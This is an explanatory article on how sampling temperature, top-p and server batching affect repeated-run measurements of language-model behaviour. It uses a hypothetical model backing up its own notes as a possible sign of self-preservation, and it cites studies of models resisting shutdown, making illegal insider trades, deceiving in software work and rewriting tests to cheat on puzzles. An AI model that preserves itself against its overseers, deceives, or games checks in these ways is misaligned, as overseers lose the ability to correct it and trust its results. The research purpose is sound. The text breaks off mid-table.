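# Sampling Temperature and Inference Nondeterminism in Experiments That Rerun a Language Model

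## What repeated runs of one prompt are meant to show

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and it often writes something different when given the same starting text again. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves therefore run it many times on one prompt, the text that sets its task, and count how often some behaviour appears. The count depends on the model, on how software picks each piece of text from the model's scores, and on the arithmetic of the server that computes those scores.

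In a hypothetical experiment, a team gives a model a routine office task, a folder of files and a place to keep working notes. The prompt does not mention backups. The team runs it 100 times, each time from a clean start, at a temperature of 1 (temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words). In 37 runs, the model backs up its own notes. The team would like to write that this model tends to preserve its notes, or even that preserving them is one of its aims. They have measured something narrower than either, and following a single reply as the model produces it helps show how much narrower.

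### How a model produces a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step, the model uses the whole text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Software then draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the reply ends.

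*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software lays these probabilities end to end as stretches between 0 and 1, then draws a number in that range. With the same model, a draw of 0.40 falls in the first stretch, so the agent looks up the order, while a draw of 0.70 falls in the second, so it escalates the case.

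A real reply contains hundreds or thousands of such draws. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations, though a model gives nearly all of them a negligible probability. So the 37 percent figure is not stored in any single place in the model. A run contains a backup because earlier draws produced a text in which a token that begins a copy command was likely, and a later draw selected that token.

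### Two ways to write the same output

The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an ordinary deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. Its starting number is the seed, and the same seed gives the same stream of numbers. This allows two descriptions of one reply, which Hydari and Iqbal set out as a pair of expressions. Without their subscripts, the first is:

Y ~ D(P(· | S))

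Here S is the information available to the agent, P(· | S) is the model's set of token probabilities given that information, D is the decoding procedure with its settings, and Y is the output. The tilde means "is a sample from". The second expression adds R, the state of the random generator:

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

If the random numbers used in sampling (R) are fixed, along with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, the model will always produce the same output. The same is true of a Monte Carlo simulation, which statisticians describe using probabilities even though any run with a known seed will repeat exactly.

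The 37 backups can be described in two ways. They are a sample that estimates a probability, and they are also the outcomes determined by 37 of the team's 100 seeds. The difference matters when somebody repeats the experiment. A team that reuses the same 100 seeds in an identical numerical environment will get the same 37 backups, which is a good check on the software but adds no information about the underlying probability. The team needs new seeds to learn more about that probability. Keeping the numerical environment identical is also harder than it looks, because a busy server can compute slightly different logits for identical requests.

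### Runs, fresh instances and the recurrence rate

A run is one execution of a model on a prompt, from the first generated token to the last action. A fresh instance is a run that begins with no memory of, or contact with, any other run. The folder has to be fresh too, because if the second run could find the first run's backup, it might repeat what the first run did.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, draw a similar distinction between the model, an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights, and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. In these terms, the team has 100 virtual instances of one model. No messages pass between them, so they cannot have copied the backup from one another. But they share the same weights and prompt, so 37 backups are not like 37 strangers independently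 having the same idea. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, treats fresh completions like these as draws from one model's output distribution and warns against analysing them as separate participants.

The recurrence rate is the share of fresh instances in which a given aim or behaviour appears, here 37 out of 100, or 0.37. It estimates what *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the "elicitation probability" of a query, which is the probability that an output sampled from that query shows the behaviour. For the backup prompt, the elicitation probability might be 0.37, 0.33 or 0.42.

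In a single run, the team would have seen a backup with a probability of about 0.37 and no backup otherwise, and could have reported either result as what the model does. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" of experimental psychology, in which an analyst treats something that varies at random as if it were constant, and so attributes its variation to another cause. A researcher who tries two prompts once each can easily mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the wording.

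The rate also depends on what the team agrees to count. The team has to decide, for example, whether to include a copy in the same folder or a temporary file that the model later deletes. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) faced this problem in *Read and Ignore*, where ten models acted as agents in simulated public offices, often with no more instruction than "Do what you want." Their production rate is the share of runs in which the agent makes an artifact or sets itself a task. This rate counts an empty file the same as a report full of wrong figures, so the researchers added a finer classification of how each run ended.

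### When a second team counts 26

Suppose a second team runs the same prompt 100 times and finds 26 backups. The lower count may mean that the second team's model is less inclined to keep its notes, or it may come from a confound, which is a difference between the two experiments, other than the one under study, that could produce the gap by itself.

Several things could explain the gap between the two teams' counts. The provider may have updated the model without changing its name. The second team may have used a lower temperature or a different top-p, a rule that restricts the draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least *p*. The two servers may compute logits differently. The teams may define a backup differently. The gap may also be due to chance. If both teams were sampling from one distribution with a backup rate of about 31 or 32 percent, a gap of 11 or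 more backups would still occur roughly one time in ten.

Lin lists sampling settings and unannounced model updates among the standard confounds in this kind of research. In one example, a personality profile is stable at a temperature of 0.2 but becomes inconsistent at 1.0. Researchers who tested one group of prompts at the low setting and another at the high one would find a difference, and might well attribute it to the prompts.

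Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one of their conditions with the same prompt, using 15 runs per model each time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, made an artifact or set itself a task in 53 percent of the original runs and in all of the repeats. If the underlying rate had been the same, all seven unproductive runs would have fallen in the original batch only about three times in a thousand. One such result is less surprising when ten models are compared, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The repeat also used the same 15 seeds. By the second of the two expressions above, identical conditions would have produced identical runs. Either something besides the seed had changed or the seed did not fully control the draws, and it is impossible to tell which from the rates alone.

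Before attributing the 11 missing backups to the model, a team has to match all other conditions, or change one factor at a time and see how the count changes.

### What the count could be evidence for

Even if nobody disputes the 37 percent figure, it can support claims of very different scope. The narrowest is that this model, given this prompt under these settings, backs up its notes in roughly 37 percent of fresh instances. More fresh runs make that estimate more precise, and the claim needs little else beyond a clear counting rule and a record of the settings.

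A claim about the model reaches further. It holds that the model tends to back up its notes across the range of prompts that somebody might give it, and here further runs of the original prompt soon stop helping. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows why with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in a score among its sources. Kishore's case is language models that grade learners' writing. When a researcher averages the grades over several wordings of the instructions, several models and several runs, the error in how the averages rank the pieces of writing has a variance of:

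A / wordings + B / models + C / (wordings × models) + E / (wordings × models × runs)

A is the variance that arises because different wordings rank the same pieces of writing differently. B is the variance that arises because different models do so, C is the variance specific to particular pairings of wording and model, and E is the variation from run to run, together with any unexplained error. Only E is divided by the number of runs, so a thousand runs of one wording shrink its contribution to almost nothing but leave A and C at full size. B drops out of the error if the claim is only about the one model. In Kishore's terms, agreement between runs generalizes to a universe containing only this prompt and this model.

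The same reasoning applies to a backup rate, and there is evidence that wording can matter a great deal. Kozachek and Srivastava paraphrased their open-ended instructions for two small models. In an education scenario with the original prompt, "Do what you want," 60 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's runs included a statement that it needed an instruction. The two rewordings were "Do whatever you would like to do" and "It is entirely up to you what you do". The share fell to zero under one and rose to 100 percent under the other. With ten runs for each rewording, luck could explain a modest shift but not a swing from none to all. In contrast, the files that Llama-3.1-8B wrote were boilerplate and never contradicted the office records, whatever the wording and scenario. A claim about the kind of thing a model does may thus hold after rewording even when a claim about its rate does not, and only a study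 that varies the prompt can show whether it does. The backup experiment therefore needs paraphrases and different tasks, with the spread of rates reported next to the average.

The strongest claim is that the model has a goal, such as preserving its notes, and makes the backup to achieve it. A high rate across many prompts would not establish this, because a habit could produce an equally high rate. Writing about software is full of advice to copy a file before changing it, and a model trained on such writing might make backups without any tendency to protect its notes in particular.

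In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) discuss the same difficulty with models that resist being shut down. The models may have a general propensity for self-preservation, or researchers may have searched for a setup that produces resistance, and could have found one for almost any behaviour. A raw rate of resistance is consistent with both explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues propose changing the circumstances, for instance by adding or removing a threat to the model, and measuring how the rate changes.

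In the backup experiment, each explanation predicts different results. If the model is protecting its notes, it should make backups more often when the folder is due for deletion, and less often when the copy would be deleted too. If it habitually copies files before working on them, neither change should matter much, and it should back up the user's spreadsheets about as readily as its own notes. Even a clear result in favour of protection would be open to dispute, since a helpful assistant might save notes from deletion because the user would want them.

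Evidence for claims this large is still limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as self-preservation and strategic deception, covering models released up to mid-2025. They assessed whether each study measured the property it named, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would apply in real use. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence rather than the probability that the property is present. No study met their standard for a stronger finding that any of the properties was present.

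## How temperature and top-p change the rate of a behaviour

The team in the example ran its prompt at a temperature of 1 and counted 37 backups in 100 runs. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model might average 26, 31 or 51 backups per 100 runs, all of which are compatible with 37 percent at a temperature of 1. The average depends on how the model's probability is distributed among the tokens that lead to a backup and the tokens that do not.

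### Temperature

Temperature comes in between the logits and the probabilities. The software divides every logit by the temperature, *T*, and then applies the softmax function as usual. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ, the probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here exp(x) means *e* to the power x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits, so the top token gains probability, and a higher one narrows them. In the customer-support example from Hydari and Iqbal, the probability of looking up the order is 0.637 at a temperature of 1, 0.869 at 0.5 and 0.453 at 2. The probability of denying the request, the least likely option, is 0.019 at 1, about 0.001 at 0.5 and 0.079 at 2. The four options keep the same ranking at all three temperatures.

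At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero. Software therefore treats 0 as a special case and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

For any two tokens *a* and *b*, the sum in the formula cancels out and leaves a simple rule for their odds:

pₐ / p_b = exp((zₐ − z_b) / T)

The odds of one token against another at temperature *T* are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that a single token decides whether the model backs up its notes, and that there are only two candidates, one of which leads to a backup. A rate of 37 percent at temperature 1 means odds of 0.37 / 0.63, or 0.587. At a temperature of 0.7, the exponent is about 1.43, so the odds fall to 0.467 and the rate to 32 percent. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, which gives odds of 0.345 and a rate of 26 percent. At 0, the model never makes a backup, because the other token always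 has the higher score.

The second team in the example counted 26 backups. If it had run the prompt at 0.5, the calculated change would explain the whole gap between the teams, even if both used the same model.

### Top-k and top-p

Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely but excludes them only when it is 0, while truncation rules exclude some tokens entirely. Top-k, the simpler of the two common truncation rules, keeps the *k* most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. If *k* is 50, the software draws from 50 candidates even when one token has almost all the probability.

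Top-p lets the number of candidates vary:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches at least *p*.
3. Keep the tokens counted so far and set all others to zero.
4. Divide each remaining probability by the total from step 2, then draw a token.

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and top-p is 0.9, the software keeps the first three and removes the fourth, because the first two total only 0.85 and the third brings the total to 0.95. The probabilities of the three remaining tokens rise slightly, to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. A behaviour that can start only with the fourth token falls from 5 percent to 0, so it will not appear however many more runs are done.

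The order of temperature scaling and truncation matters whenever the temperature is not 1. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that three widely used software packages for running models (Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature before truncation. A fourth, llama.cpp, truncates first by default.

When temperature is applied before top-p, a temperature of 0.5 changes the four probabilities to roughly 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. The first two together now exceed 0.9, so top-p removes the third token as well, and a behaviour that had a 10 percent chance disappears. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are about 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. The first three no longer reach 0.9, so the fourth token returns with a 12 percent chance. Its chance stays at zero up to a temperature of about 1.6, then jumps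 to 10 percent. In llama.cpp's order, the fourth token is missing at every temperature, and the third is present at every temperature except 0.

With a real vocabulary, top-p keeps far more tokens at high temperatures. Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that a top-p of 0.9 kept at each step while ten models wrote long texts. The median was 2 at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2. They also ran coding agents, models that work on software by issuing commands, on 100 real programming issues. At a temperature of 1, agents based on Qwen3.5-9B resolved 33 to 37 of the issues, whichever truncation rule they used. At a temperature of 2, the agents with top-p resolved none because their commands became garbled within a few turns.

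Agents using a different rule, top-nσ, resolved 51 issues at the same temperature. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Dividing all logits by the temperature scales the distances and the standard deviation equally, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. The collapse therefore came from combining that temperature with top-p, and the model could still resolve issues. If backups became rare at a temperature of 2, the team would first have to check whether the model could still write a valid copy command.

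### Why real behaviour departs from the one-token curve

The 26 percent figure for a temperature of 0.5 assumes one decisive token and one alternative. Small changes to that assumption alter the curve a lot. In each of the three cases below, the model makes a backup in 37 percent of runs at a temperature of 1 without truncation.

| Temperature | One token, one alternative | One token, three equal alternatives | One choice, then a ten-token command |
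|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 51% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 43% | 36% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 20% |

In the middle case, the model has three ways of carrying on without a backup, each with a probability of 0.21. Their combined probability is higher than that of making a backup, but making a backup is more likely than any one of them. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the backup more likely, and greedy decoding produces it every time. The effect of temperature can thus depend more on whether a behaviour is the most likely single option than on whether it occurs in most runs.

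In the last case, the model first chooses between making a backup, with a probability of 0.40, and a single alternative, with a probability of 0.60. If it chooses the backup, it then has to write ten tokens correctly, with a probability of 0.9925 each, and any mistake spoils the command. Raising the temperature makes the model choose the backup more often but also makes mistakes more common, so the rate of successful backups rises at first and then falls.

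An agent's run contains many such choices, and the agent can also get stuck. *GPTNT* (2026), which tests whether pairs of agents can cooperate to defuse a virtual bomb, found in preliminary experiments that models at temperatures of 0.3 and below repeated the same unproductive thoughts and actions. An agent that gets caught in a loop early in the task may never reach the point where a backup is an option.

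When a published rate pools many prompts, the effect of temperature depends on how the behaviour is spread across them. Suppose a model almost always shows a behaviour on 60 prompts out of 100 and almost never on the other 40. The pooled rate is about 60 percent at any moderate temperature, because temperature has little effect on a choice that is already nearly certain. A model that shows the behaviour 60 percent of the time on each prompt at a temperature of 1 would have the same pooled rate, but that rate could move to 0 or 100 percent under greedy decoding.

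### What temperature sweeps have found

A temperature sweep repeats an experiment at several temperatures and holds everything else constant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports one of the most detailed sweeps of an unwanted behaviour. In its scenario, a model acting as an agent can engage in illegal insider trading. The study ran seven models 300 times each at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. It set top-p to 1, which switches truncation off.

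DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3 percent of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3 percent at 0.6, and the rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7 percent at 0 to about 30 percent at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 declined slightly as the temperature rose, staying between 59 and 76 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B hardly ever made the trade at any setting. When Libert and colleagues repeated batches of 300 runs at a fixed temperature, the rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. That variation explains little of DeepSeek's 48-point rise, but it could explain a good part of Mistral's spread.

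The one-token curve fits these results poorly. For Qwen3, a rate of 30 percent at a temperature of 1 would imply about 6 percent at 0.3. But more than half of the model's total rise had occurred by 0.3, so the actual rate there was about 16 percent or more. The curve fits DeepSeek even less well, since DeepSeek's rate rises and then falls as temperature increases. Harmless changes to the scenario, such as new wording or different company names, affected DeepSeek more than temperature did, moving its rate by up to 70.7 points at a fixed temperature of 0.7.

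The eleven temperature settings for GPT-5 may have been eleven repetitions of the same setting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that the company's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, rejects any temperature other than the default of 1 for GPT-5. The measured rate of zero is still valid, but it may apply only to that default.

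Models can also differ sharply on an ordinary task. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a study of taxation when AI agents make economic decisions for people, had five models choose working hours and compared each choice with a fixed reference. Each model made 240 decisions at each temperature. The table shows how many of these decisions differed from the reference.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
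|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| GLM | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| GPT-mini | 68 | 66 | 73 |
| Qwen | 72 | 76 | 76 |

Of these models, only DeepSeek comes close to the simple curve. If all 240 decisions were alike, 35 departures at 0.7 would imply about four at 0.3, and the researchers counted one. GPT-mini and Qwen departed often at every temperature, which suggests that most of their departures were the models' most likely answers rather than chance results of sampling.

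Some behaviours become rarer as the temperature rises. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that a model can either solve or cheat on, for instance by rewriting the test that checks its answer. One model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96.3 percent of attempts at a temperature of 0 and on 85.0 percent at 1. The rate for another, based on Qwen2.5-3B, barely changed, going from 60.7 to 60.0 percent. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to training. The larger model had first learned from examples that included a few cases of cheating, which they argue concentrated its output on one stereotyped response.

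Pooling results across puzzles could also explain the smaller model's steady rate. If the model had a 60 percent chance of cheating on every puzzle, greedy decoding should have changed the rate considerably. It probably cheats reliably on some puzzles and rarely on others, or increases on some puzzles cancel decreases on others. Rates for individual puzzles would show which explanation is right.

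An average compliance rate can hide growing inconsistency, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) covers four models and 876 harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate, which measures how often a model switches between refusing and complying with the same request, rose from 5.1 percent at a temperature of 0 to 23.6 percent at 1. Yet overall compliance across the four models was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0 percent. The researchers suggest that the models may have become less coherent at that setting rather than safer.

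Temperature also affects how often instances of one model agree. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players had to match one another's choices in some rounds and avoid matching in others. Copies of the same model agreed more often at the lowest temperature each model allowed than at the highest. Some of the agreement between fresh instances therefore comes from the sampling setting.

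Several other sweeps found little or no effect. *SPINE* (2026) tested whether models abandon a position under sustained pressure from a user. DeepSeek V4 Pro had given way by the 25th turn in 91 to 93 percent of cases at all four temperatures tested. A conversation that long pushes the rate towards 100 percent at any temperature, but the rates were also similar after five turns. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B tended to adopt a majority's opinion almost equally at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, though the sweep did not include 1, a common default. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reran its experiment at 0 with the models that allowed it, and most of the findings matched those at 1.

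Truncation can make a model look insensitive to temperature, so a temperature sweep with truncation on measures the combined effect of both settings. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, ran two unnamed models as agents at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best at around 0.85 to 1.0 and got worse above that. The other did best at 0.55 but changed less overall, and the researchers think its tighter top-p and top-k settings may be the reason.

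Across these experiments, a behaviour may be most common at temperature 0, at an intermediate temperature, or at no clear temperature. So the backup team can't use its 37 percent to work out the rate at another temperature. It would have to run the prompt again at that temperature, if the model's provider allows it.

### Which settings a researcher can still choose

Many providers no longer let developers set temperature or top-p. Anthropic released a new version of its API on 21 October 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The new version rejects any request that includes temperature, top-p or top-k, even at the default value, and runs requests without them at a temperature of 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), a report on the company's migration guide. Developers can still send the three settings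 through the older version, dated 1 June 2023.

The older version does not help with a sweep on newer models. Anthropic states in its guide to Claude Opus 5 that any non-default value for the three settings produces an error on that model, as on Opus 4.7, and its documentation gives the same rule for Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts other values, but text generated with them might not carry Anthropic's watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as AI-generated. A sweep could therefore change the watermarking along with the temperature.

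OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, allows requests to set temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so users cannot change either setting on those models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but experiments that vary temperature or top-p on them must run without reasoning, so the results may not apply to the way most people use these models.

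A researcher who can't set the temperature has a partial substitute if the API returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They can then use the odds rule to calculate how another temperature would change a single token choice. But according to the same guide, OpenAI also requires developers to leave out the request for those probabilities whenever reasoning is on.

Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists temperature as unmodifiable for Kimi K2.6 and top-p as fixed at 0.95. A fixed top-p below 1 can permanently remove behaviours that begin with an unlikely token. The phrase "default settings" conveys little, since the company's other models have default temperatures of 0.6 (the Kimi K2 series), 1.0 (its "thinking" variants) and 0.0 (the older moonshot-v1 series).

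Google's Gemini models have allowed more adjustment of sampling settings. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) ran a Gemini flash-lite model at temperatures of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. The model's defaults were a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. It also allowed a top-p of 1, but its default top-k stayed on. Even when a model accepts a temperature setting, its output may not vary. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) set Gemini 3 Pro to a temperature of 0.7 and still had to specify a top-p of 0.95 before the model's output began to vary.

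Researchers have full control over sampling when they run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. But the model may come with a file of recommended sampling settings that the software applies automatically. *Silicon Samples* disabled these files before its sweep so that no hidden top-p or top-k would interfere.

With fixed settings, every request to a model runs at the same temperature and top-p, so a difference in these settings cannot explain why two teams get different counts. This rules out one explanation for the gap between 37 and 26 backups, as long as the provider does not change the defaults between the two experiments. Ordinary users also get these settings, so the measured rate is closer to the rate in practice.

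Nobody outside the company can then find out whether a rate depends on the setting. A backup rate of 37 percent might be stable from 0.3 to 1, as the conformity results were from 0.1 to 0.5, or it might change steeply with the setting, as DeepSeek's did. Researchers also cannot use greedy decoding as an experimental condition.

Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because some models do not let the experimenter choose the sampling settings. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in software work, set the temperature to 0 where possible and used the provider's default elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8, which had one of the lowest rates of deception, accepts only its default settings. Changing the temperature alone moved DeepSeek's insider-trading rate by 48 points, so a ranking of models run at different settings may partly reflect those settings. Running every model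 at a temperature of 1 would have avoided much of the problem, though their default top-p and top-k values could still differ.

A rejected request at least alerts the researcher, but some intermediaries (companies that pass requests on to many providers) drop the setting without returning an error. OpenRouter (2026) states that it silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, and that the request still succeeds. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Claude Sonnet 5. A team that ran a temperature sweep this way would find about the same rate at every setting, and might report that temperature doesn't affect the behaviour. To check for this, the team can send one open-ended prompt many times at the lowest and highest settings. If the replies are equally varied at both, the setting probably had no effect.

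## Why identical requests are computed differently

Suppose the backup team holds the prompt, weights, temperature, top-p and seed constant. Two identical requests can still produce different replies, because the server may compute slightly different logits for them. This inference nondeterminism begins with rounding, before any sampling takes place.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and uses an exponent to set the scale. One common format, bfloat16 or BF16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent even whole numbers and nothing else. The exact sum of 256 and 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule takes it down to 256. The total therefore depends on the order of addition:

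(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

More precise number formats reduce the effect of addition order but do not eliminate it. BF16 stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. In BF16 the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise, while FP32 gives the same total both ways. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits of the total even in FP32.

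A forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into one set of logits, contains billions of additions. GPUs, the chips that run most language models, usually keep running totals in FP32 and round to BF16 afterwards, so changing the order of addition changes the result less often than the toy example suggests. Some results still differ, and the differences pass through dozens of layers before they reach the logits.

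### Timing or batch size

Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order in which its terms are added. A common explanation for why that order varies between identical requests is timing. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and if each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the variation to the scheduling of parallel threads.

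In September 2025, Horace He challenged this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched the first bit for bit. Adding results in the order they arrive requires an operation called an atomic add, and a typical forward pass contains none. Programmers can divide a sum among cores without it. For example, five cores can each add up 20 of 100 numbers, and a last step can add the five subtotals in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first.

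LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model, can be an exception. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the package's batch-invariant mode replaces atomic adds in part of the code for these adapters. A team that tests a model fine-tuned this way without that mode may therefore see timing effects.

For ordinary models, Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together because a GPU is inefficient when it handles one at a time. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, can give a different result for the same request when the batch size changes. In one demonstration, the lab's Horace He computed the first row of a matrix product alone and then as part of 2,048 rows. Each method gave the same result every time, but the two results differed by up to 1,669. The inputs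 ran evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, so huge positive and negative terms nearly cancelled and the rounding errors stood out.

A server that computes the same results whenever it receives the same set of requests can still give a user different results for an identical request. The user sees only their own request, and the others in the set vary with how busy the server is. This also applies to servers that use other kinds of chip.

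Thinking Machines Lab also tested a whole model, generating 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of 0. Greedy decoding should have produced the same text every time, but there were 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies shared their first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where they named Feynman's birthplace. Of these, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

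That last result is strong evidence that batching is the main cause, since the new kernels did not make the cores finish in a regular order. The data from Yuan and colleagues can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because they compared different GPUs, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes, all of which change the planned order of addition, and did not compare repeats of one fixed batch.

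The figure of 80 texts comes from one prompt on one server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar tests on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Over 50 trials, the ordinary software gave between 1 and 18 distinct outputs, depending on the prompt and the attention kernels. With batch-invariant kernels, each test gave only one distinct output.

### How the batch changes a sum

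Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain the mechanism with a kernel that adds up four numbers for each request. Take the numbers 256, 1, 1 and 1, and a chip with two cores. If there is only one request, one core would sit idle, so the kernel splits the sum:

(256 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

If there are four requests, both cores have plenty to do, and each adds up whole requests from left to right:

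((256 + 1) + 1) + 1 = 256

The exact sum is 259, and both results are valid BF16 answers to it. The three other requests changed the first request's result even though none of their numbers entered its sum.

Three main operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers. The simplest is normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The usual version, RMSNorm, uses the average of the squares of those numbers. In a large batch, each core can compute the whole sum for a token. In a small batch, there are more cores than tokens, so a fast kernel splits each token's sum among several cores.

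Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in a forward pass. Each number in the result is a sum of products, and kernels compute these numbers in rectangular tiles. A 1,024 by 1,024 result has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to fully occupy a large GPU. A kernel can then split each sum into parts and add the parts at the end, a method known as split-K. Batch size also affects which hardware instruction the kernel uses. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its capacity on 32, and the alternatives may add the products in a different order.

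Attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, adds up contributions from across the text. During generation, each request computes attention for only one new token at a time, so there is little parallel work unless the kernel splits up the earlier text. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four parts of 250. In a busier batch, it might use two parts of 500 or one part of 1,000, and each choice groups the additions differently.

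Many servers process long prompts in chunks. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server with 8,192-token chunks. The first chunk holds all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so where the second prompt is cut depends on the length of the first. Reusing stored work from earlier prompts can also change how the additions are grouped.

Even if each kernel's results don't depend on the batch, a request's output can change when the server chooses among kernels according to the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that serving software does this for attention, mixture-of-experts layers and communication between GPUs. The effect of a choice is hard to predict without measuring it. Switching between two tile widths in attention changed 31 of 32 output values on one model, but 18 alternative settings for the expert layers of another gave the same results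 as the standard setting, bit for bit. *Vosti* (2026) argues that a guarantee of identical results has to cover the whole system, because the scheduler and the cache determine what each kernel receives.

### Four degrees of repeatability

People call a server "deterministic" when they mean quite different things. Zhao and colleagues give exact definitions for two of them. Let *F*ₙ be a kernel that processes a batch *X* of *n* requests, and let *F*ₙ(*X*)ᵢ be its result for request number *i*. The kernel is batch-invariant if

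xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

for all batch sizes *n* and *m* and all positions *i* and *j*. In words, a request gets the same result in any batch and at any place in it. A weaker property, position invariance, only requires that a request can change places within a batch of fixed size. If *P* is any reordering of the batch, the condition is

Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X)

| Property | What can change without affecting the result | Does standard serving software have it? |
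|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Only the time of the run | Usually |
| Position invariance | The request's place in a batch of fixed size | For most operations |
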